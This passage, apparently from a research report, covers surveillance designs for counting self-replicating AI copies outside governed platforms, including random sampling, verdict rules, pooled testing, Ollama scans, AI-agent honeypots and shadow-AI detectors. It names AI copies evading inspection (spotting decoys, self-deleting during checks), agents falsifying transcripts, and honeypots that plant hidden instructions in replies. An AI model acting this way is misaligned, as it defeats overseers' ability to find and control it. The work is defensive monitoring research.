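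Reports from residents weaken the effect, because they arrive whether or not the officer visits. Ideally, the first neighbourhood would get 48 per cent of the visits. Under the model's formula, it gets 46 per cent if residents' reports have the same weight as the officer's own discoveries, but 29 per cent if they have only a twentieth of the total weight. The owners of television boxes rarely report anything, so investigators of AI copies would be close to the second case. Ensign and colleagues also show how to correct the data fed into such a system to prevent the loop.

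A simple safeguard is to choose a fixed share of inspections at random, whatever earlier inspections found. The American tax authority, the IRS, similarly audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate how much tax people underpay, and separately audits returns that look suspicious to collect money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test ways of combining the two. An algorithm that picked only the returns predicted to yield the most collected plenty of money but gave badly biased estimates of total underpayment. Even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias.

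To eliminate the bias, Henderson and colleagues designed a method in which every return has a known chance of selection. It groups returns by predicted risk, picks riskier groups more often, and then chooses returns at random within the selected group. Each audited return is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a return with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten returns.

The same weighting works for copies. Suppose 100,000 of the ten million devices are known trouble spots, such as an unpatched model of television box, and host 5,000 copies. The other 9.9 million devices host another 5,000, and investigators can make 30,000 checks.

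| Checks in trouble spots | Checks elsewhere | Copies found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 1,500 | No estimate of the total |
| 24,000 | 6,000 | 1,203 | 2,900 |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 758 | 1,800 |
| 300 (all checks random) | 29,700 | 30 | 1,800 |

An even split between random checks and checks of trouble spots estimates the total as precisely as a completely random survey and finds 25 times as many copies. Investigators find the most copies by checking only the trouble spots, but they would then miss any growth elsewhere. The best split depends on how well they know the trouble spots, so a programme that is just starting should lean towards random checks.

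If the only goal is early discovery, a purely random survey is a poor choice. In *Optimising risk-based surveillance for early detection of invasive plant pathogens*, Mastin, Gottwald and colleagues (2020) simulated 1,000 invasions of Florida by citrus greening. They searched for the 20 one-kilometre squares where yearly inspections were most likely to find the disease before it reached 1 per cent of trees. Random squares did worst, but the 20 highest-risk squares were not the best either, because they lay close together and tended to be infected in the same simulated invasions. Once inspectors are checking one high-risk square, checking its neighbour adds little, so they do better to visit a different area even if its risk is lower.

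The best squares to inspect were spread across the state when inspectors recognised nearly every infected tree, but clustered in a few hot spots when inspectors missed most of them, because repeated inspections there made up for the misses. Early detectors of AI copies may well be poor, which favours concentrating the targeted checks and makes it even more important to set aside some random ones.

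### The records to keep

The number of AI copies found means little without the number of checks made. American doctors who report influenza-like illness also report how many patients they saw that week, so that a busy week does not look like an epidemic. The table lists the smallest set of records that would distinguish between the explanations for a low or flat count. Providers can collect all of these records on their own platforms except those in the last row.

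| Record, for each generation or week | What it helps to determine |
|---|---|
| Imports, including blocked attempts | Whether inflow from outside is changing |
| Local copies, listed separately, with unknown origins as a third group | Whether copies sustain themselves on the platform |
| Inspections made, and the number that found a copy | Whether finds changed because of effort |
| Reports waiting for investigation | Whether enforcement is at capacity |
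| Age at removal, split into time before and after the report | Whether detection or removal is getting slower |
| Planted test copies, and the share that monitoring flagged | Whether sensitivity is changing |
| Niche sample: machines checked, how investigators chose them, copies found | Whether copies are multiplying outside |

The sample list should include machines that investigators could not reach. If a tenth of owners refuse an inspection, their devices may be in better or worse condition than the rest. Analysts can calculate the result under both extremes, as Cauchemez and colleagues recommend for cases of unknown origin.

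### When to report "controlled"

The analyst uses the records to reach one of three verdicts on the whole population: growing, controlled or unknown. "Controlled" means that the population is shrinking everywhere, including in the niche. By design, the rule below needs only one piece of strong evidence for "growing" but requires every condition to hold for "controlled". All confidence limits are one-sided at the 99 per cent level, which is stricter than usual because the analyst repeats the tests each generation.

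| Verdict | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Growing | The lower limit is above 1 for either the niche sample's growth factor or the local reproduction number on governed platforms |
| Controlled | Both upper limits are below 1, the backlog and imports are not rising, and monitoring still flags the usual share of test copies |
| Unknown | Any other combination, or any missing record |

If only imports are rising, the verdict is "unknown", because a higher spillover rate could also explain the rise. The analyst should then take a larger sample of the niche. The verdict for a full niche is also "unknown", because the number of copies is neither growing nor shrinking, so the analyst should publish the estimated number beside the verdict.

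If the niche sample contains no copies, the analyst cannot calculate a growth factor and can report only an upper limit on the number of copies. That limit needs an expiry date. After 30,000 checks that find no copies, the niche may still hold up to 1,000. At the example's growth rate, 1,000 copies become 10,000 in 38 days.

### The rule and the bare count, generation by generation

In this example, everything on the governed platforms seems to improve. There are initially 10,000 niche copies and 286 governed ones, and the ratio between them is stable. Operators then cut the local reproduction number on the governed platforms from 0.5 to 0.1. Niche copies also become warier of the clouds, so their spillover rate falls from 0.02 by a quarter each generation. Each niche copy still produces 1.2 niche copies in the next generation. Investigators check a random sample of 30,000 of the ten million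 devices each generation, with perfect accuracy.

For comparison, a second analyst uses only the governed count and reports "controlled" after three falls in a row and "growing" after three rises. The table gives expected numbers.

| Generation | Niche copies (hidden) | Governed copies | Imports | Copies in niche sample | Verdict from the governed count | Verdict from all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
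| 0 | 10,000 | 286 | 167 | 30 | None yet | Unknown |
| 1 | 12,003 | 229 | 200 | 36 | None yet | Unknown |
| 2 | 14,406 | 203 | 180 | 43 | None yet | Unknown |
| 3 | 17,289 | 182 | 162 | 52 | Controlled | Growing |
| 4 | 20,749 | 164 | 146 | 62 | Controlled | Growing |
| 5 | 24,900 | 148 | 131 | 75 | Controlled | Growing |
| 6 | 29,881 | 133 | 118 | 90 | Controlled | Growing |

In generation 3, the two analysts reach opposite conclusions. By generation 6, the governed count has more than halved while the niche has tripled. Separating imports from local copies doesn't help here, because imports also fall when the niche grows by 20 per cent but spillover drops by 25 per cent. The backlog is empty and local control is excellent. Without the niche sample, an analyst who followed the full rule would have reported "unknown" throughout, which is less useful than "growing" but far better than "controlled".

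Chance could delay the correct verdict, because the niche sample has a probability of about 60 per cent of passing the test by generation 3 and over 90 per cent by generation 4.

The rule must also allow analysts to report control when it is real. Suppose manufacturers patch enough devices to cut the niche average from 1.2 to 0.8, with nothing else changed. The expected niche sample then shrinks from 30 copies to 24, 19, 15 and 12. The governed count rises from 286 to 343 in generation 1, because that generation's imports come from the niche at its old size, then falls to 332, 294 and 250. With these expected numbers, both analysts report "controlled" in generation 4. The full rule causes no delay in this case, although an unlucky sample could delay the report by a generation or two.

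### False alarms and costs

A test at the 1 per cent level gives a false alarm in one of every hundred periods without growth. An analyst who used a separate block of four generations for each test would run about 30 tests a year and get a false alarm roughly every three years. At the usual 5 per cent level, the analyst would get three every two years. Repeating the test each generation on overlapping data, as in the worked example, raises both rates.

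False positives in the checks are a bigger threat. If a check wrongly flags one clean device in 1,000, a survey of 30,000 devices produces about 30 false finds. The first survey in the table would report 60 copies instead of 30, and the fourth 82 instead of 52. Growth over those three generations would appear to be 36 per cent instead of 73. Investigators therefore have to confirm every find before they count it. The studies of plant disease assume that laboratories do this. St-Onge and colleagues leave false positives out of their model, an omission they say matters most for rare but dangerous pathogens.

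Smaller surveys cost less but detect growth later. With 3,000 checks per generation instead of 30,000, the expected counts in the example pass the test in generation 7 instead of generation 3. By then the niche has grown 3.6-fold instead of 1.7-fold. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much harder removal becomes as the population grows.

Choosing survey sites carefully can save more money than using a cheaper test. In the Florida simulations, Mastin, Gottwald and colleagues compared the yearly cost of reaching the same chances of detection, from 50 to 95 per cent. The average cost was $3,594 for their optimised sites, $7,534 for the best conventional method of choosing risky sites, and $42,092 for random sites. These figures depend on the simulation describing the spread correctly, although the optimised sites usually kept their advantage when the researchers changed the disease's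 arrival rate.

A more advanced test is not always worth its price. A 2019 study by Mastin and colleagues compared two ways to detect a rhododendron disease in Britain. A portable test costs £16 per plant, including the visit, and detects infection after three days. Visual inspection costs £10 and detects it only after 14 days, but trained inspectors recognised 65 per cent of infected samples, while the portable test detected 53 per cent. Achieving the same result with the portable test would cost 1.9 times as much, because the disease spreads so slowly that detecting it 11 days earlier hardly matters.

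Growth of about 6 per cent a day would reverse the ranking. The two-platform example grows at almost exactly that rate, so at these prices and sensitivities the two methods would cost about the same. If growth were faster, paying for earlier detection would be worthwhile.

### Inspecting people's homes

In the first random survey, 999 of every 1,000 devices would contain no copy. At 30,000 checks every three days, inspectors would make about 3.7 million checks a year on a population of ten million devices, mostly in private homes. The checks would therefore burden many people who have done nothing wrong, a complaint critics also make about the IRS's random audits. Henderson and colleagues say one advantage of their better-targeted methods is that fewer audits end with no change to the tax bill.

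Pooled samples are less intrusive. *A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot* reports six months of testing at two connected airports, one in each country, without any contact with travellers. The results cannot identify a passenger. *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness* cautions that such aggregate data can suggest a variant is present in a sample but provide little information about individuals.

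An internet provider might look for signs of copies in the combined traffic of 100 households. If one household in 1,000 hosts a copy, about 9.5 per cent of these pools would contain at least one. Testing 300 pools would give about 29 positives, while inspecting the same 30,000 households separately would find about 30 copies. Pooling works only if one copy's traffic is detectable in the combined traffic of 100 households, which nobody has shown.

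Pooled counts also understate growth, because a pool counts as one positive whether it contains one copy or several. If the niche grows tenfold, 63 per cent of pools contain a copy, and the number of positive pools rises only 6.6-fold. If it grows fiftyfold, more than 99 per cent of pools contain a copy, and the count can hardly rise further. An analyst can correct for this by estimating the share of clean households from the share of clean pools, but only until almost no pools are clean.

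Using volunteers would avoid the problem of consent, but people who agree to regular inspections probably update their devices more often than others do, so the panel would tend to underestimate the size of the niche. The panel's estimate of the trend could still be right if the difference between volunteers and others stayed constant.

### Copies that learn where the sensors are

Unlike citrus bacteria, AI copies might try to evade inspection. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts during the July attack, and a copy that can recognise a decoy or a monitored device could avoid it. A fixed set of sensors could then show a flat count while copies multiplied elsewhere.

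A fresh random sample is harder to avoid, because copies can't learn which machines investigators will choose next. Investigators should keep the list secret until the survey is over. To assure outsiders that nobody swapped machines with copies on them for clean ones, they could publish the list in encrypted form beforehand and the key afterwards.

Keeping secret which machines will be inspected is not enough if copies can detect an inspection in progress and delete themselves or stop running. Planted test copies won't reveal this problem unless they behave the same way. Harmless ones that wait to be found would overstate the inspection's sensitivity.

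Fixed sensors remain useful alongside the random sample because they run continuously and cost less per observation. Comparing the two also gives evidence of avoidance. If the count in the random sample grows by 20 per cent a generation while the fixed sensors' count stays level, either copies have learned to avoid the sensors or growth has moved to other kinds of machine. Investigators can test the first explanation by secretly installing new sensors of the same kind. If the new sensors find copies at the random sample's higher rate, the old ones need replacing.

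## Available sensors: who can observe weakly monitored AI computing today

A random sample of weakly monitored machines would give the best evidence about AI copies outside governed platforms, but nobody appears to be taking one. In a report led by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) write that policymakers lack an empirical basis for assessing the threat from AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Researchers, companies and governments collect other data, but mostly from machines that somebody already monitors.

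### Open model servers

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own computer. By default it answers requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned for open Ollama servers for 293 days and found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026), which covered the study in January, puts a little over 30 per cent of them in China.

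A copy could run on one of these servers, or run elsewhere and use the server's model without breaking in, since many servers require no password. Nearly half offer tool calling, which lets a model run code and operate other software. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) reports finding many requests in his honeypot logs asking the question in the title, which he interprets as a search for open models to use. The logs don't show whether a person, a script or an AI agent sent them.

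The figure of 175,108 includes every server that appeared at any time in the 293 days. About 36 per cent appeared only once, while 13 per cent produced nearly 76 per cent of the 7.23 million observations. These persistent servers therefore averaged about 240 appearances each, which is consistent with roughly one scan a day. If scans were daily, about 24,700 servers were visible on an average day, about a seventh of the total.

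The number of servers in people's homes is also unclear. One classification places 56 per cent on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Another places 32 per cent on telecom and residential networks, the same share as on the largest clouds. The two figures differ by about 42,000 servers. Up to 19 per cent fit no category, and SentinelLABS notes that security teams often can't identify who is responsible for the activity they observe.

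The scans miss any machine that keeps Ollama's default setting or uses a home router that blocks incoming connections. A copy has little reason to open its model to strangers, and one that did would look like a hobbyist's server. If one copy in 100 left its server open by mistake, the 10,000 niche copies in the two-platform example would add 100 servers to the 24,700. After 38 days of growth they would add 1,000, and an analyst who noticed the increase would probably attribute it to Ollama's popularity.

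### Decoys that recognise AI agents

An ordinary honeypot records break-in attempts but doesn't show whether an AI system is behind them. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) adds two tests to a standard decoy server. The first puts hidden instructions in the server's replies, which a language model may follow but an ordinary script ignores. The second measures response times, because a model usually responds more slowly than a script but faster than a person.

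In about three months, the project's honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents. By December 2025, its public page, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 attempts. Fourteen of these responded to the hidden instructions, and three of the 14 also had the timing of an AI agent. The 14 came from only seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

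If the later total includes the first deployment, potential agents fell from about 2.7 a month to about 0.5. But the monthly number of attempts of all kinds also fell, by about 70 per cent. Potential agents per million attempts went from 0.98 to 0.71, a difference that chance could easily explain, so the counts are not good evidence of either growth or decline.

These counts are also likely to be too low, because a model that ignores hidden instructions would be mistaken for a script, and so would an agent that writes an ordinary attack program and lets it carry out the attack. Neither test shows whether an agent can copy itself. An agent that a criminal runs from a laptop could look exactly like one that has spread to a television box.

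A few decoys would also record very little of a large population's activity. If 10,000 copies each tried 3.6 random addresses a minute, a hundredth of the rate in the Code Red simulation, together they would reach any particular decoy about once every 83 days. A thousand decoys would record about twelve attempts a day, enough to show a trend. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that existing honeypot operators start collecting data on AI agents, which could provide such numbers without new decoys. Network telescopes cover far more addresses, but they don't send replies, which is where a test would be hidden.

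### Company computers

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, look for AI agents that employees run without their employer's approval. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands on the machine, but many ordinary programs do the same. A detector that looks only at behaviour cannot distinguish between what Canale and Soulis call "behavioural twins", which are programs that behave identically and differ only in their identity or in the service they contact.

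Their open-source program for Windows, Agent Detector, therefore also checks whether the remote service belongs to an AI provider. They tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, including three behavioural twins, and repeated each case five times. The table gives the majority result for each case.

| Detection method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
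|---|---|---|
| Names of known products | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a web connection that starts a command shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection that starts a command shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Agent Detector also found an agent that used a model server on the same machine, through the port that Ollama uses. It can therefore find some of the closed servers that internet scans miss.

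Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the perfect score overstates how well the program would work in practice. They had used some of the test cases to correct earlier errors, and they scanned within seconds of each agent's start. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of the five runs. The program raised no false alarms on the nine harmless workloads, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 28 per cent.

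When an AI provider shares internet addresses with unrelated services, Agent Detector has to rely on Windows' temporary record of recently used internet names, so the timing of a scan matters a great deal. In a separate test with four such providers, it recognised no connection after 295 seconds, although the agents stayed connected. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that kept one connection open.

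Repeated scans help detect agents that connect and disconnect. The detector found one such agent in 15 of 40 scans at random times. At that rate, eight hourly scans would have a 98 per cent chance of finding it at least once, if it ran all day and the scans were independent. Scans at fixed times may not be independent. Canale and Soulis missed this agent in all five runs of the main tests with administrator rights because the scans kept falling at nearly the same point in its cycle.

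The detector also missed an agent that had run for only five seconds, one inside a Linux environment on the Windows machine, and one that reached its model through an unknown relay. It does not cover personal devices that the company does not manage. It is meant for employees who aren't hiding anything, and Canale and Soulis concede that such a program "cannot win against a determined local administrator". The same limit would apply to a copy that broke in and gained administrator rights.

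Nobody knows how much these tools would find across many companies. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI use, but that figure comes from the vendor's own customers. Canale and Soulis propose a field study to measure how common unapproved agents are.

Canale and Soulis also model how employees' agents create unapproved programs, some of which create more. Their growth model is much like the one for a governed platform with imports. They know of no measurement of how fast such programs reproduce, so this key number is missing for company laptops too.

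### Misuse reports from developers

AI developers can sometimes see more of an attack than its victims can. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recount that in September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, probably backed by the Chinese state, using Claude against about thirty organisations at once. Each victim's records would have covered only one part of the campaign.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A population of AI copies growing by a fifth every three days would have increased 3.6-fold in that time. In another, suspected Russian spies had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware and rebuild it until none did. If AI copies evaded detection this way, counts from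 antivirus software could fall while infections rose.

These reports can't show how fast misuse is growing. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical, so a longer list next year could reflect more misuse, better detection or a different choice of cases.

Developers see only the requests sent to their own models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used both Claude and OpenAI's models, so neither company's records would have covered the whole attack. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own hardware, as niche copies might, no developer has any record of what they do with it.

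### Identity checks on cloud customers

Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department published its proposal in January 2024 (Justia, 2024). *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in a copy from March 2025. Since then, the department appears to have neither issued a final rule nor withdrawn the proposal.

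The proposed rule lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. A March notice (Federal Register, 2026) extends the national emergency behind the 2021 order but does not mention the proposed rule.

A final rule could produce some data about small hosts. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for the proposal, says it would also apply to foreign resellers of American cloud services. That might help investigators track customers who move between hosting companies through one reseller, as MaxiDed's customers did. But a copy that used a stolen account would appear under the account owner's verified name. The rule would also produce no data on copies running on home devices or on servers they had broken into, because those copies would not be customers of any provider.

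A different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, or 12 million units on the official scale of processing performance. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must ask whether foreign data centres have such customers. The answers would identify some very large customers, but an AI copy that fits on one server needs far less computing than the threshold.

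### Duties to report incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers of the most capable models to report incidents. These reports would come mainly from firms that already keep detailed logs. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it would not have shortened the 54 days that OpenAI took to discover the Medicare break-in.

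Small models mostly fall outside these duties. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's reporting duty applies to models that pose a systemic risk, which the EU presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 30 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens took about 6.5 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. Models small enough to run on household devices are therefore the least likely to be covered.

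California's law also gives the public a way to report incidents involving covered models. The owner of a television box could in principle use it, but would first have to notice that an AI system was running on the box and identify it.

### Coverage by type of machine

The table shows what each source could reveal about copies on each type of machine. An empty cell means the source would miss copies there even if they were multiplying quickly. "If open" means the copy's model server accepts requests from the internet, and "if it attacks a decoy" means the copy happens to target a honeypot.

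A copy that keeps its server closed and picks its targets carefully would escape both those sources. The table lists no other source for hijacked servers and home devices. Internet providers can quarantine infected homes, as one did with Mirai, but they first need evidence of which homes are infected.

| Source | Developers' own services | Large clouds | Small hosts | Managed company laptops | Hijacked servers | Home devices |
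|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans for Ollama servers | | If open | If open | If open | If open | If open |
| AI-agent honeypots | | If it attacks a decoy | If it attacks a decoy | If it attacks a decoy | If it attacks a decoy | If it attacks a decoy |
| Agent Detector | | | | Some agents on Windows | | |
| Developers' misuse reports | Selected cases | | | | | |
| US customer identification (proposed) | | Names of foreign customers | Names of foreign customers of US hosts and their resellers | | | |
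| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | | Some very large customers | | | | |
| California, New York and EU incident reports | Serious incidents that developers discover | | | | | |
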